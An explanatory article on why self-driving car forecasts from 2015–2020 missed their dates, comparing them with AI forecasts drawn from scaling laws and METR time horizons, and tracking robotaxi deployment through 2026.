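# Missed self-driving car timelines and what they imply for AI forecasts based on scaling

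## What is the argument from driverless cars to AI forecasts?

A driverless car is one that software drives on public roads, with nobody on board responsible for the driving. Between about 2015 and 2020, many executives, analysts and journalists predicted that these cars would be common by about 2020 or soon after. The driving systems kept improving, but service for the public arrived years later than predicted and in far fewer places. Writers on artificial intelligence now treat the episode as a test case for forecasting. Some argue that using trends in language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) or in robots to predict the date of real-world automation repeats the car forecasters' mistake. Others reply that driving is an unusual task, or that well-informed people never made the mistake.

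The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an early version of the argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in May 2019. Brooks reasoned that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive, so it cannot arrive before driverless cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, expected those cars to spread over 30 to 50 years, so by this reasoning AGI would take at least as long. This argument depends on driving being one of the abilities AGI must have, so it does not directly apply to an AI that automates office work and never drives. The broader argument is about the forecasting method, because people predicted a date for driverless cars by extrapolating from progress that looked steady, and the date was wrong.

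### Levels of driving automation

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. It defines six levels by what the software does and what a person must still do.

| Level | What the software does | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure | Where it works |
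|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warnings or brief emergency action | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | All of the driving | Software | A person, when the car asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | All of the driving | Software | Software | Limited conditions |
| 5 | All of the driving | Software | Software | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

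Traffic jam assist, an example from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, is a level 2 feature. In a freeway jam, the software keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control at any moment. A driverless taxi that serves one district of a city is level 4. If a component fails, the car itself must reach a safe stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. A level 5 car could drive itself on any road and in any weather that an ordinarily skilled driver could manage, so its owner could send it empty to the airport to fetch the family. No company claimed to have reached level 5 as of January 2026, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

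At levels 1 and 2, software helps to steer, brake and accelerate, but a person in the car must keep watch and stays responsible. Both levels are commonly called driver assistance, though SAE International uses that name only for level 1 and calls the pair "driver support". In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that responsibility. A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire in driverless operation.

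A feature's automation level describes what the manufacturer designed it to do. SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests can establish the level, and a level 4 prototype is still level 4 with a test driver behind the wheel. The level therefore doesn't show how often the software makes mistakes.

### Service areas and human helpers

A system's service area, which engineers call its operational design domain, is the set of places, roads, weather and hours in which it may drive. It can be very small. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "driverless vehicles" that doesn't specify a service area could already have been true when it was made.

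Companies usually test on public roads with a safety driver, who takes over when the system makes a mistake. A disengagement occurs when the system or the safety driver switches off the automated driving. According to a press report that Brooks cites, Uber in 2019 was far from its goal of one intervention every 13 miles. Disengagement and intervention counts depend on how difficult the roads are and how cautious the safety driver is, as well as on the software.

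Once the safety driver leaves, staff elsewhere can still help a driverless car. In remote assistance, they send advice or commands when the car meets a situation its software can't handle, but the software still does the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time, and SAE International does not count this as automation.

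Critics and companies disagree about how much remote assistance a "driverless" service may use. Brooks argues that robotaxis which call on remote staff fall somewhat short of level 4. The standard that defines the levels does not support this, since its examples of remote assistance involve level 4 vehicles. Brooks's economic point still holds, because a service that needs many helpers saves less on drivers' wages. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked junctions.

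### Scaling laws and time horizons

A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's average error falls as developers add data, computing power or model size. The best-known one is for language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that these models' prediction error followed a power law, so every tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by the same percentage. The pattern held across seven orders of magnitude.

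Driving has a similar regularity. At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models on about 447,000 hours of driving by people. Each model saw five seconds of traffic and predicted how the cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next eleven. The best error L for a given amount of computing C fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

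where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing does not lower. If b were −0.1, ten times the computing would leave 79% of the error above the floor, and a hundred times would leave 63%. The team then let the models drive a simulated car. Failures, which included collisions and progress far ahead of or far behind a human driver's, also became rarer with more computing.

A scaling law contains no dates, so a forecaster who wants one must also estimate how fast computing will grow and how low the error has to fall before customers and regulators accept the product. The forecaster must also assume that the measured error tracks the failures that customers and regulators care about.

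Time horizons come closer to giving a forecast with dates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to an AI. It fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time the humans took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the AI's chance of success on that curve is 50%. This length measures how difficult the task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

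*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024, it appeared to have doubled faster, perhaps every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, though models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

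The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

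### Average error and reliability

Average error can fall a long way before a product becomes dependable. Most miles are routine, so software can improve its average by getting better at routine driving. The remaining failures come from the long tail, the very large set of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If a car handles 99.9% of miles without a mistake, someone who travels 10,000 miles a year would still experience ten mistakes a year. Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99% success to 99.9%, adding a "nine" of reliability. Adding another nine to this car would still leave one mistake a year.

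A reader offered a ride in a Tesla on its driver-assistance software as proof of progress. Brooks had attended the 1987 conference at which Ernst Dickmanns announced automated driving at 90 kilometres per hour on a German autobahn, and he called the progress since then breathtaking. But he answered that good performance in the average case still does not cover the unusual cases, which delayed deployment.

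METR's curve allows a rough calculation of the same gap for software. With h for the 50% horizon and t for the length of a task, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β·log₂(t/h)))

and the slope β averaged about 0.6 on METR's tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For 80% success the formula gives tasks about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which matches what Kwa, West and colleagues measured. For 99% it gives tasks about 200 times shorter. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% would then reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds.

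That last figure comes from extending a curve well past the data. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace. If they do, AI would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length seven to eight doublings after reaching 50%, or about two and a half years later if horizons double every four months and four and a half years later if they double every seven.

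### Demonstration, permitted use and wide use

A forecast about automation can concern any of three events. In a demonstration, a system performs the task under conditions its makers or testers chose, often with a person ready to step in. Permitted use begins when the company and the authorities let the system do the actual work without that person, inside some service area. Wide use means the system does a substantial share of the work, or most people who want the service can get it. Dickmanns's autobahn drive was a demonstration, and the first robotaxi came decades later.

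Much of the disagreement over car forecasts comes from confusing these events. Urmson told interviewers in 2019 that small deployments would begin within five years and that the technology would then phase in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks and a commenter on his post both quoted Urmson correctly, but Brooks took the long phase-in as evidence that driverless cars were far off, while the commenter took the early deployments as evidence that they were near. Brooks later argued more generally that research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they assume a single speed for all of them.

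Time horizons are the same kind of evidence as demonstrations. METR explains that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could take over every job, because the tasks come mostly from software and related fields and have clear, checkable goals. The human times are also those of a newcomer to the project, who lacks an experienced employee's background. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. She had extended the trend from about five hours to just under 20, then raised the estimate in case progress had sped up. By March, she judged her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But she had underestimated performance on a test suite, and employers could still be slow to hand over the work.

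### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A learned driving system improved steadily.
2. Informed people inferred from that improvement a date for wide use.
3. The date passed by years without wide use.
4. The causes of the delay were general, and not peculiar to driving.
5. So dates inferred from trends in language models or robots deserve the same discount.

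Measurements of miles between disengagements, crash rates and failures in simulation over time are relevant to premise 1. For example, METR estimates that Tesla's driver-assistance system has doubled its performance about every 20 months. The Waymo scaling law dates from 2025, so nobody could have used it in 2016 to forecast when driverless cars would arrive.

Premise 2 is about what people believed and why, so the evidence for it is dated statements, along with what the speaker knew, their reasons and their financial interest. A date that an executive announced to please investors is weak evidence about the dangers of extrapolation. In *Self-driving car bets*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023) denies that informed people were overconfident. In 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone Christiano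 consulted, including three people who worked on the cars, thought the chance was lower than that. These private estimates were less confident than the public forecasts that Brooks has collected from executives.

Records of permits, cities, fleets and rides can show whether premise 3 is true if the test is fixed in advance. Under the test Brooks proposed in 2019, the car has no safety driver, members of the public pay and choose their destination, and the streets are ordinary ones shared with human drivers. This tests for permitted use. Testing a forecast of wide use also requires a threshold, such as a number of cities or a share of trips.

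Premise 4 needs evidence from engineering and regulatory history about what held the cars back, and a comparison with other fields to show whether they face the same obstacles. Christiano accepts one general cause, the large gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which outsiders underestimate throughout machine learning. But Christiano thinks driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, whereas programmers can test and reconsider their code before anyone relies on it. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested another possible difference, that a car's neural network must run on a small, low-power onboard chip and so has much less room to grow than a language model in a data centre.

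The record of AI forecasts that gave dates since the car episode bears on premise 5, as does the similarity of the new tasks to driving. Robots may be a harder case than cars. Brooks contrasts a car's three controls (steering, engine and brake) with the roughly 80 joints of a humanoid robot.

It also matters whether "discount" means a lower probability or a longer wait. Christiano gave the ten-city outcome 60% in 2016. He later thought that 30–40% would have been right on the same evidence, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. A longer wait can be measured in years or in doublings, and the conversion depends on the doubling time. Eight doublings take more than 13 years at the 20-month pace that METR estimated for Tesla, but less than three years at a four-month pace.

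## What was predicted between 2015 and 2020, and by whom?

In these years, most of the executives, officials and analysts who gave dates chose ones between 2017 and 2021. Their predictions ranged from a single drive across the United States to a million robotaxis, and some of the people making them were selling the product.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a new date for self-driving cars almost every year. He gave one in a December 2015 interview for Korosec's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015), and another a month later in a tweet that Fortune (2016) reprinted. On a press call in October 2016, he promised a coast-to-coast drive, as quoted in Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2016). At an investor event in April 2019, he promised robotaxis, and Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) has the fullest wording. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2021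 January 01* (2021) lists two more dates from 2020.

Anthony Foxx, the US Transportation Secretary, gave two interviews in 2016, one published in BuzzFeed News' *Self-Driving Cars Will Go Mainstream In 5 Years, Transportation Secretary Says* and the other conducted by Warren for *The future of America is driverless* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *The move to a driverless future* (2015) includes an early forecast by Karl Brauer, a car analyst at Kelley Blue Book.

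| Speaker | Date said | Claim | Deadline | Stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer | January 2015 | Self-driving cars become a reality | 2020 | "Could" | World Economic Forum |
| Google | December 2015 | Its driverless technology is on the market | 2020 | "Hopes" | Korosec |
| Musk | December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | December 2017 | "I think" | Korosec |
| Musk | January 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles can summon a car from New York | About January 2018 | "Should" | Fortune |
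| Foxx | Summer 2016 | People can get into an autonomous car | 2021 or earlier | "Could be" | BuzzFeed News |
| Ford | Summer 2016 | Mass production of autonomous vehicles | 2021 | "Plans" | BuzzFeed News |
| Foxx | September 2016 | Families can call a car to take them to work or school | 2021 | "Will" | Warren |
| Musk | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to Times Square and parks | End of 2017 | "I feel pretty good about this goal" | Business Insider |
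| Musk | 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas | About 2019 | None recorded | Brooks |
| Urmson | March 2018 | Tens of thousands of driverless vehicles | 2020 or 2021 | Partners "would like to see" it | Brooks |
| Musk | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | "For sure" | Inverse |
| Urmson | April 2019 | Small deployments, then a gradual phase-in | 2024, then 30 to 50 years | "I think" | Brooks |
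| Musk | July 2020 | Level 5 | End of 2020 | None recorded | Brooks |
| Musk | December 2020 | Full autonomy | 2021 | None recorded | Brooks |

None of these speakers gave a probability. The only signs of how sure they were are words such as "could" and "for sure".

### What the promises covered

In 2015, Musk forecast when the technology would work on any road and in any conditions. He expected regulators to need about another year, and five years or more in some places. His forecast therefore implied a legal driverless car in 2018 at the earliest, and in 2022 or later in some places. His safety standard was that the car should be less likely than a person to have an accident.

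The coast-to-coast drive was a smaller promise than permitted use, because it only required a demonstration on one route. On the same call, according to Fehrenbacher (2016), Musk warned that validating the software and winning approval would take longer. Tesla missed the deadline for the drive and had still not made it in 2019.

Musk said a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Fortune (2019) understood him to mean that over a million Teslas would have the equipment by mid-2020, ready for Tesla to switch on the feature later that year. Tesla could promise so many so soon because it planned to turn cars it had already sold into taxis with a software update. Musk limited the forecast to places where regulators allowed robotaxis, and he expected at least one approval in 2020.

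Foxx's claim grew as other people repeated it. In the first interview, when asked when people would be able to get into an autonomous car, he said he thought it could be five years or less. BuzzFeed News put "mainstream" in its headline. Warren then asked him to describe November 2021, and he gave a more ambitious answer, with autonomous vehicles operating "across the country" and his daughter, by then 16, using a service and having no driving licence. Five years later, the blog post *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) repeated a claim that Foxx had forecast fully autonomous cars "everywhere by 2021". A few robotaxis in each of many cities would have fit "across the country" but not "everywhere".

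Reporters summarised the Google and Ford targets without specifying a service area. A company could meet such a target with one small fleet in one suburb, while readers imagined cars that drove anywhere.

### The evidence behind the dates

In 2015 Musk told Korosec that Tesla already had "all the pieces" and needed to refine them and make them work in a huge number of environments, which he thought would take thousands of people two years. But Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk drops his prediction of full autonomous driving* (2015) put the team for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, at only about 50 people on software and 100 on hardware, not counting the staff of its supplier Mobileye.

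Musk knew that the long tail of rare situations was the hard part of self-driving. In the same interview, he called demonstrations easy and production software hard, and he mocked a rival programmer whose 2,000 lines of code could not cover the "8 billion corner cases of earth". He still expected Tesla to deal with those cases in two years, which underestimated how long they would take.

In October 2016, Musk announced that every new Tesla had the hardware for level 5 self-driving. *Hands at 10 and 2* (Brown, 2021) quotes his remarks. Even if the cameras and computers had been sufficient, that would not have shown when the software would be ready.

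Tesla also cited the distance its customers drove. *How Tesla Is Rolling Out Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Sterling Anderson, the head of Autopilot, said cars with the new sensors had driven about 780 million miles since October 2014. Autopilot had been on for roughly 100 million miles over the previous seven months. At the 2019 event, another Tesla executive, Stuart Bowers, put automated lane changes at more than 100,000 a day, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). These figures measured how much data Tesla could collect. They don't give a failure rate, because a person supervised the car throughout and the figures don't include how often that person had to step in. Anderson warned that impressing spectators on a ten-mile stretch was far easier than handling every situation in the world.

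Others relied on prototypes, rides and one another's plans. Brauer's forecast appeared just after Google announced its first complete prototype. Foxx had toured Silicon Valley several times and ridden in Google's cars. Urmson, by then running the start-up Aurora, mentioned 2020 or 2021, which was the timetable that Aurora's partners wanted. Reporters added to the impression of momentum by listing announcements together. Korosec (2016) mentioned Google's 2020 target alongside General Motors' purchase of Cruise, a developer of driverless cars, for more than $1 billion. BuzzFeed News reported Foxx's forecast along with Ford's plan and an Uber trial in Pittsburgh, where the cars still had people behind the wheel.

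Musk came closest to basing his forecasts on a trend. Electrek reported that at Stanford in October 2015 he suggested judging progress in AI by whether one's predicted dates were getting closer or further away, because he saw no other quantitative measure. In September 2014 he expected self-driving technology in five or six years, in October 2015 in about three, and in December 2015 in two. His expected date had moved from about 2020 to the end of 2017 in 15 months, which by his measure meant that the technology was improving quickly.

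This method treats the forecaster's opinion as a measurement of the car's progress. If Musk became more optimistic for any reason, including a good demonstration or a rival's announcement, the method would show faster progress. It also failed by its own standard, because in December 2020 Musk was still predicting full autonomy within about a year.

None of the statements in the table cites a failure rate measured over several years, or a curve fitted to one. This affects the second premise of the argument about AI, which is that people inferred a date from steady improvement. These speakers did see improvement, but they used judgment to get from it to a date. A forecaster who extends the trend in METR's time horizons uses a more explicit method, which can be wrong in different ways.

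### Promises to investors and buyers

Tesla had a financial reason to name early dates. In 2016 it began selling a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to Deccan Chronicle (2019). The feature's value to buyers depended partly on what the software would do later. Transport Topics' *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla's Costly New Calling* also linked the robotaxi announcement to growing worries about demand for Tesla's cars.

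At the 2019 event, Tesla estimated that a robotaxi could earn its owner a gross profit of $30,000 a year after the company took 20 to 30% of the fares. Musk also showed a slide with revenue of hundreds of thousands of dollars per vehicle. He explained some of the figures by saying "we just randomly threw some numbers on there", according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

Brooks later wrote that the robotaxi prediction had certainly helped Tesla's share price. But the shares fell 3.9% immediately afterwards, which Fortune took as a sign that investors were sceptical. Repeated promises may still have supported the price over a longer period. A financial motive does not prove that Musk disbelieved his dates, but it makes them weaker evidence.

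### Brooks's collection and his own forecasts

Many accounts of failed self-driving car predictions rely on a list that Rodney Brooks has shown in talks and blog posts for years. He copied it from a web page as it stood on 27 March 2017. The list gives predictions by senior executives, with the year each executive made the prediction and the year they expected it to come true. Brooks counted 21 predictions in January 2021 and 20 in January 2026, when he found that none had come true.

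By Brooks's 2021 count, twelve of the 21 deadlines on the list had passed by the end of 2020, three fell in 2021, and six fell in 2024 or later. One of the later deadlines came from the chairman of Daimler, the parent of Mercedes-Benz, who said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, according to Brooks (2020). Brooks judged the predictions as a group "wildly overoptimistic".

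The list is also a biased sample, because it includes only executives who named a date in public, and those who expected the technology to take 30 years had little reason to do so. It is good evidence that many companies set dates they could not meet, but it can't show what share of the industry believed those dates.

Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 because he thought the press and the public expected too much too soon, including the imminent end of truck-driving jobs. He gave most of them as "no earlier than" dates. His main forecasts on driverless cars, taken from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), were as follows:

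| Event | No earlier than |
|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 |
| Driverless package delivery in a very restricted part of a major US city | 2023 |
| Taxi services in ten major US cities, over wider areas, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 |
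| A taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere, even if only within a restricted area | 2032 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 |
| Most US cities keep human drivers out of most of their downtown | 2045 |

The first date is uncertain by a year, because Brooks's scorecards for 2020 and 2021 give it as 2022. His reasons were mostly about deployment. He expected early taxis to use marked stops, much like buses, and he thought expansion to ten cities would depend on sensors becoming cheap enough to leave unused while a person drove. He also expected cities to ban human drivers from some areas to make driverless cars easier to run, with the first ban coming between 2027 and 2031.

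Brooks defined what would count as success far more specifically than the executives did. But a "no earlier than" date can prove too pessimistic if the technology arrives early, and it stays formally correct however long the delay. Brooks also gave no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether he thought a ten-city service in 2024 had a 20% chance or almost none.

### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano made an even-odds bet on self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023, then made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50 to 60% in mid-2017, and less than half by 2018.

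With a 60% chance of winning, an even-odds bet has an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar staked. Christiano could probably have asked for better odds, given how sceptical the others were, but he wanted to state his view openly and attract as many bets as possible. He later thought the 2016 evidence justified a probability of 30 to 40%, which would give the same bet an expected loss of 20 to 40 cents per dollar.

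His evidence was thin, as he has openly acknowledged. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and one or two hours on the forecast. Much of his case rested on the general principle that seven years is a long time and people are too confident when they extrapolate from a technology's current limits. The three people he consulted who worked on the cars thought his number was crazy.

Christiano lost the bets in July 2023. Only Phoenix clearly met the terms, and other services had waiting lists or restricted hours. Nearly all the bets were on the same event, so they count as one failed forecast rather than a dozen. The failure is also weak evidence about who had the right probability in 2016. A sceptic who gave a 10% chance that ten cities would meet the terms had put 90% on what happened, and Christiano had put 40% on it, so the result favours the sceptic by only 2.25 to 1.

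Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, allowing for bad weather. Christiano hadn't meant his 60% to include that requirement. When he conceded, he expected the service to reach ten of the 50 largest US cities in about another two and a half years, or three and a half with the commute requirement.

### Was there a consensus?

Brooks and Christiano disagree about how optimistic people were in these years. Brooks wrote in 2020 that a majority had believed driverless cars were imminent. Christiano attributes the impression of wild overoptimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. He argues that even the valuations could make sense with a modest probability of success, because the potential market was very large.

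Press reports from the time support Christiano in part. When Musk gave his two-year forecast in December 2015, Leftlane News' *Musk* described the consensus among established carmakers as 2025 to 2030. Market analysts also disagreed about scale. Juniper Research forecast almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles on the road by 2025, with consumer adoption taking off in 2021, according to The Fast Mode. I-Connect007's *Global Autonomous Cars/Driverless Cars Market Report* forecast a market of 138,089 units by 2024. Juniper's number is about 145 times larger. Even if Juniper counted all cars on the road and the other forecast counted only one year's market, that would explain only part of the gap.

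But some of the early optimism came from people who knew the technology well. Brooks quotes a report that Urmson, while leading Google's project, had hoped his son would not need a driving licence because driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020. This was a hope, which is weaker than a forecast, but Urmson knew far more about the cars than Foxx, who said much the same about his daughter. Christiano, meanwhile, was describing the views of a small circle of contacts seven years later. Only three of them worked on the cars, so the group is no more representative of the industry than the executives on Brooks's list.

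The two accounts are also partly compatible, because the forecasts were about different events. An engineer could expect a first service in one city by 2020 and still think ten cities by 2023 very unlikely. An executive who gave a date for a first product and an engineer who doubted wide availability might therefore have held the same belief about the technology. Such doubts are harder to reconcile with Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis or Foxx's forecast about families across the country.

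The second premise of the argument about AI therefore holds for a group of prominent people speaking in public, several of whom had products to sell or relied on what companies told them. It is still unclear whether most specialists agreed with their predicted dates, and the few private probability estimates on record suggest that many did not.

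## What has been deployed, and how late is it?

By December 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project, was carrying passengers in driverless cars in 14 American cities. How late that is depends on the forecast. The first driverless service for the public opened in 2020, the year by which Google had hoped to have its technology on the market. Ten cities had such a service about three years after the deadline in Christiano's bet. The privately owned driverless car that Musk expected by the end of 2017 had not arrived by the start of 2026.

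### The first services

In November 2017, Waymo announced that it was testing cars on public roads near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. Four months later, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in nearby Tempe. Uber suspended its road tests and in 2020 agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area.

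Companies next competed in San Francisco, where Brooks credits Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, with the first regular service in the downtown of a major city. On 10 August 2023, California regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge fares throughout the city at all hours. Less than a week later, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many autonomous vehicle collisions will the California DMV record*, the city asked the regulators to pause the approvals. That October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her underneath it. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024. Since then, Waymo has accounted for nearly all the growth in American robotaxis.

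### Waymo's growth

At the end of 2024, Waymo served Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it had just opened 80 square miles to the public (Fortune, 2024). It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025. On 24 February 2026, it started service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, when Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

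Waymo's service in a new city can start very small. In Houston, it began with dozens of cars and selected riders in a service area of roughly 25 square miles, according to Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026). That is about 4% of the city. Waymo then enlarges the area in steps. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company added nearly 250 square miles across five regions in one week of October 2026.

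Waymo's fleet has roughly tripled in 18 months, from 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, when a recall covered every vehicle (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These cars make more than half a million trips a week, or about 16 a day each.

Most of Waymo's trips are in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September, based on state data. If the national total was then about half a million, California had roughly 70% of it, and the 11 cities in other states averaged about 13,000 rides a week each. Counting cities makes the service look more evenly spread than it is.

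Growth has also been uneven. California rides fell from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to September's record. Hubbard links the dip to the loss of freeway driving that summer.

### The freeway pauses of 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and has had to stop them twice. The first pause came in May 2026, after several robotaxis passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

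The change did not fix the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety and barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every other city too. It reported no collisions or injuries from the US 101 incidents.

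Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned places where a person directs traffic by hand, because the cars did not reliably stay stopped when police signalled them to.

A service area can shrink as well as grow. In December 2026, Waymo served almost three times as many cities as a year earlier, but it no longer offered rides on a type of road that it had opened to the public only in November 2025.

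### Tesla, Zoox, China and trucks

Tesla started a ride service in Austin in June 2025 for invited riders, many of them fans with large online followings, according to Fortune (2025). It began with about 30 cars, each with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat to step in if needed. Musk said in October that the Austin fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year, and in November that it would double, which would have meant about 60 cars. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis had either a human driver on board or a chase car behind them. An empty car followed by a chase car is in driverless operation, unlike one with an employee ready to intervene, but it saves no labour.

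Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs purpose-built vehicles without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Its rides were free at the start of 2026, and riders had to apply. In mid-2026, Brooks still did not consider the San Francisco service really open to the public.

China has robotaxi services similar in size to Waymo's. Baidu's was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late October 2025, so American figures alone understate how much the technology is used worldwide.

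Driverless trucks now operate commercially on some routes. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. In December 2026, the fleet-software company Samsara extended its record-keeping tools to driverless trucks from Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Hauliers can now record the automated parts of a journey without assigning those hours to any driver. The end of truck-driving jobs is still a long way off, and Brooks thought in 2018 that people expected it far too soon.

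### When did ten cities have a service?

Christiano conceded his ten-city bet partly because some services had waiting lists, so the natural test for a city is whether anyone can download an app and ride there. Five cities met this test by the end of 2025, if Austin and Atlanta count. Waymo announced the two Florida openings of April 2026 in *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) and the later openings in short notices headed *From the road* (2026).

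| Opened to anyone in 2026 | Cities | Running total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Miami, Orlando | 7 | Waymo |
| 25 June | Nashville | 8 | Waymo |
| 4 August | Dallas | 9 | Waymo |
| 20 August | Houston | 10 | Waymo |
| 14 October | San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa | 13 | Waymo |

On this count, the condition was met on 20 August 2026, a little over three years late. Three of the cities could arguably be excluded. Orlando is not among the 50 largest US cities, which matters for the forecast Christiano made when he conceded, and riders in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber, which may send a human driver instead. But leaving out any or all of these cities moves the date only to 14 October. Counting services for invited riders would make the date earlier, February 2026, which is about two years and seven months late.

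Some of the bets required the service to cover half of a city's commutes. Houston's first service area was too small for that, and long commutes are slower everywhere now that the cars no longer use freeways. Probably fewer than ten cities meet this version of the bet even now.

"Three years late" also needs care, because Christiano gave a probability and not a date. He thought there was a 60% chance of ten cities by July 2023, so they came more than three years after his median date. A sceptic who gave 10% expected ten cities well after 2023 and may have found 2026 early. When Christiano conceded, he allowed two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest cities, and it took about three and a quarter.

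### Scoring the public forecasts

By the end of 2025, eighteen of the twenty executive predictions on Brooks's list had fallen due, some as much as seven years earlier. Brooks found that none had come true by its date or since. This is his own judgment, and he does not count a service that relies on remote staff as self-driving.

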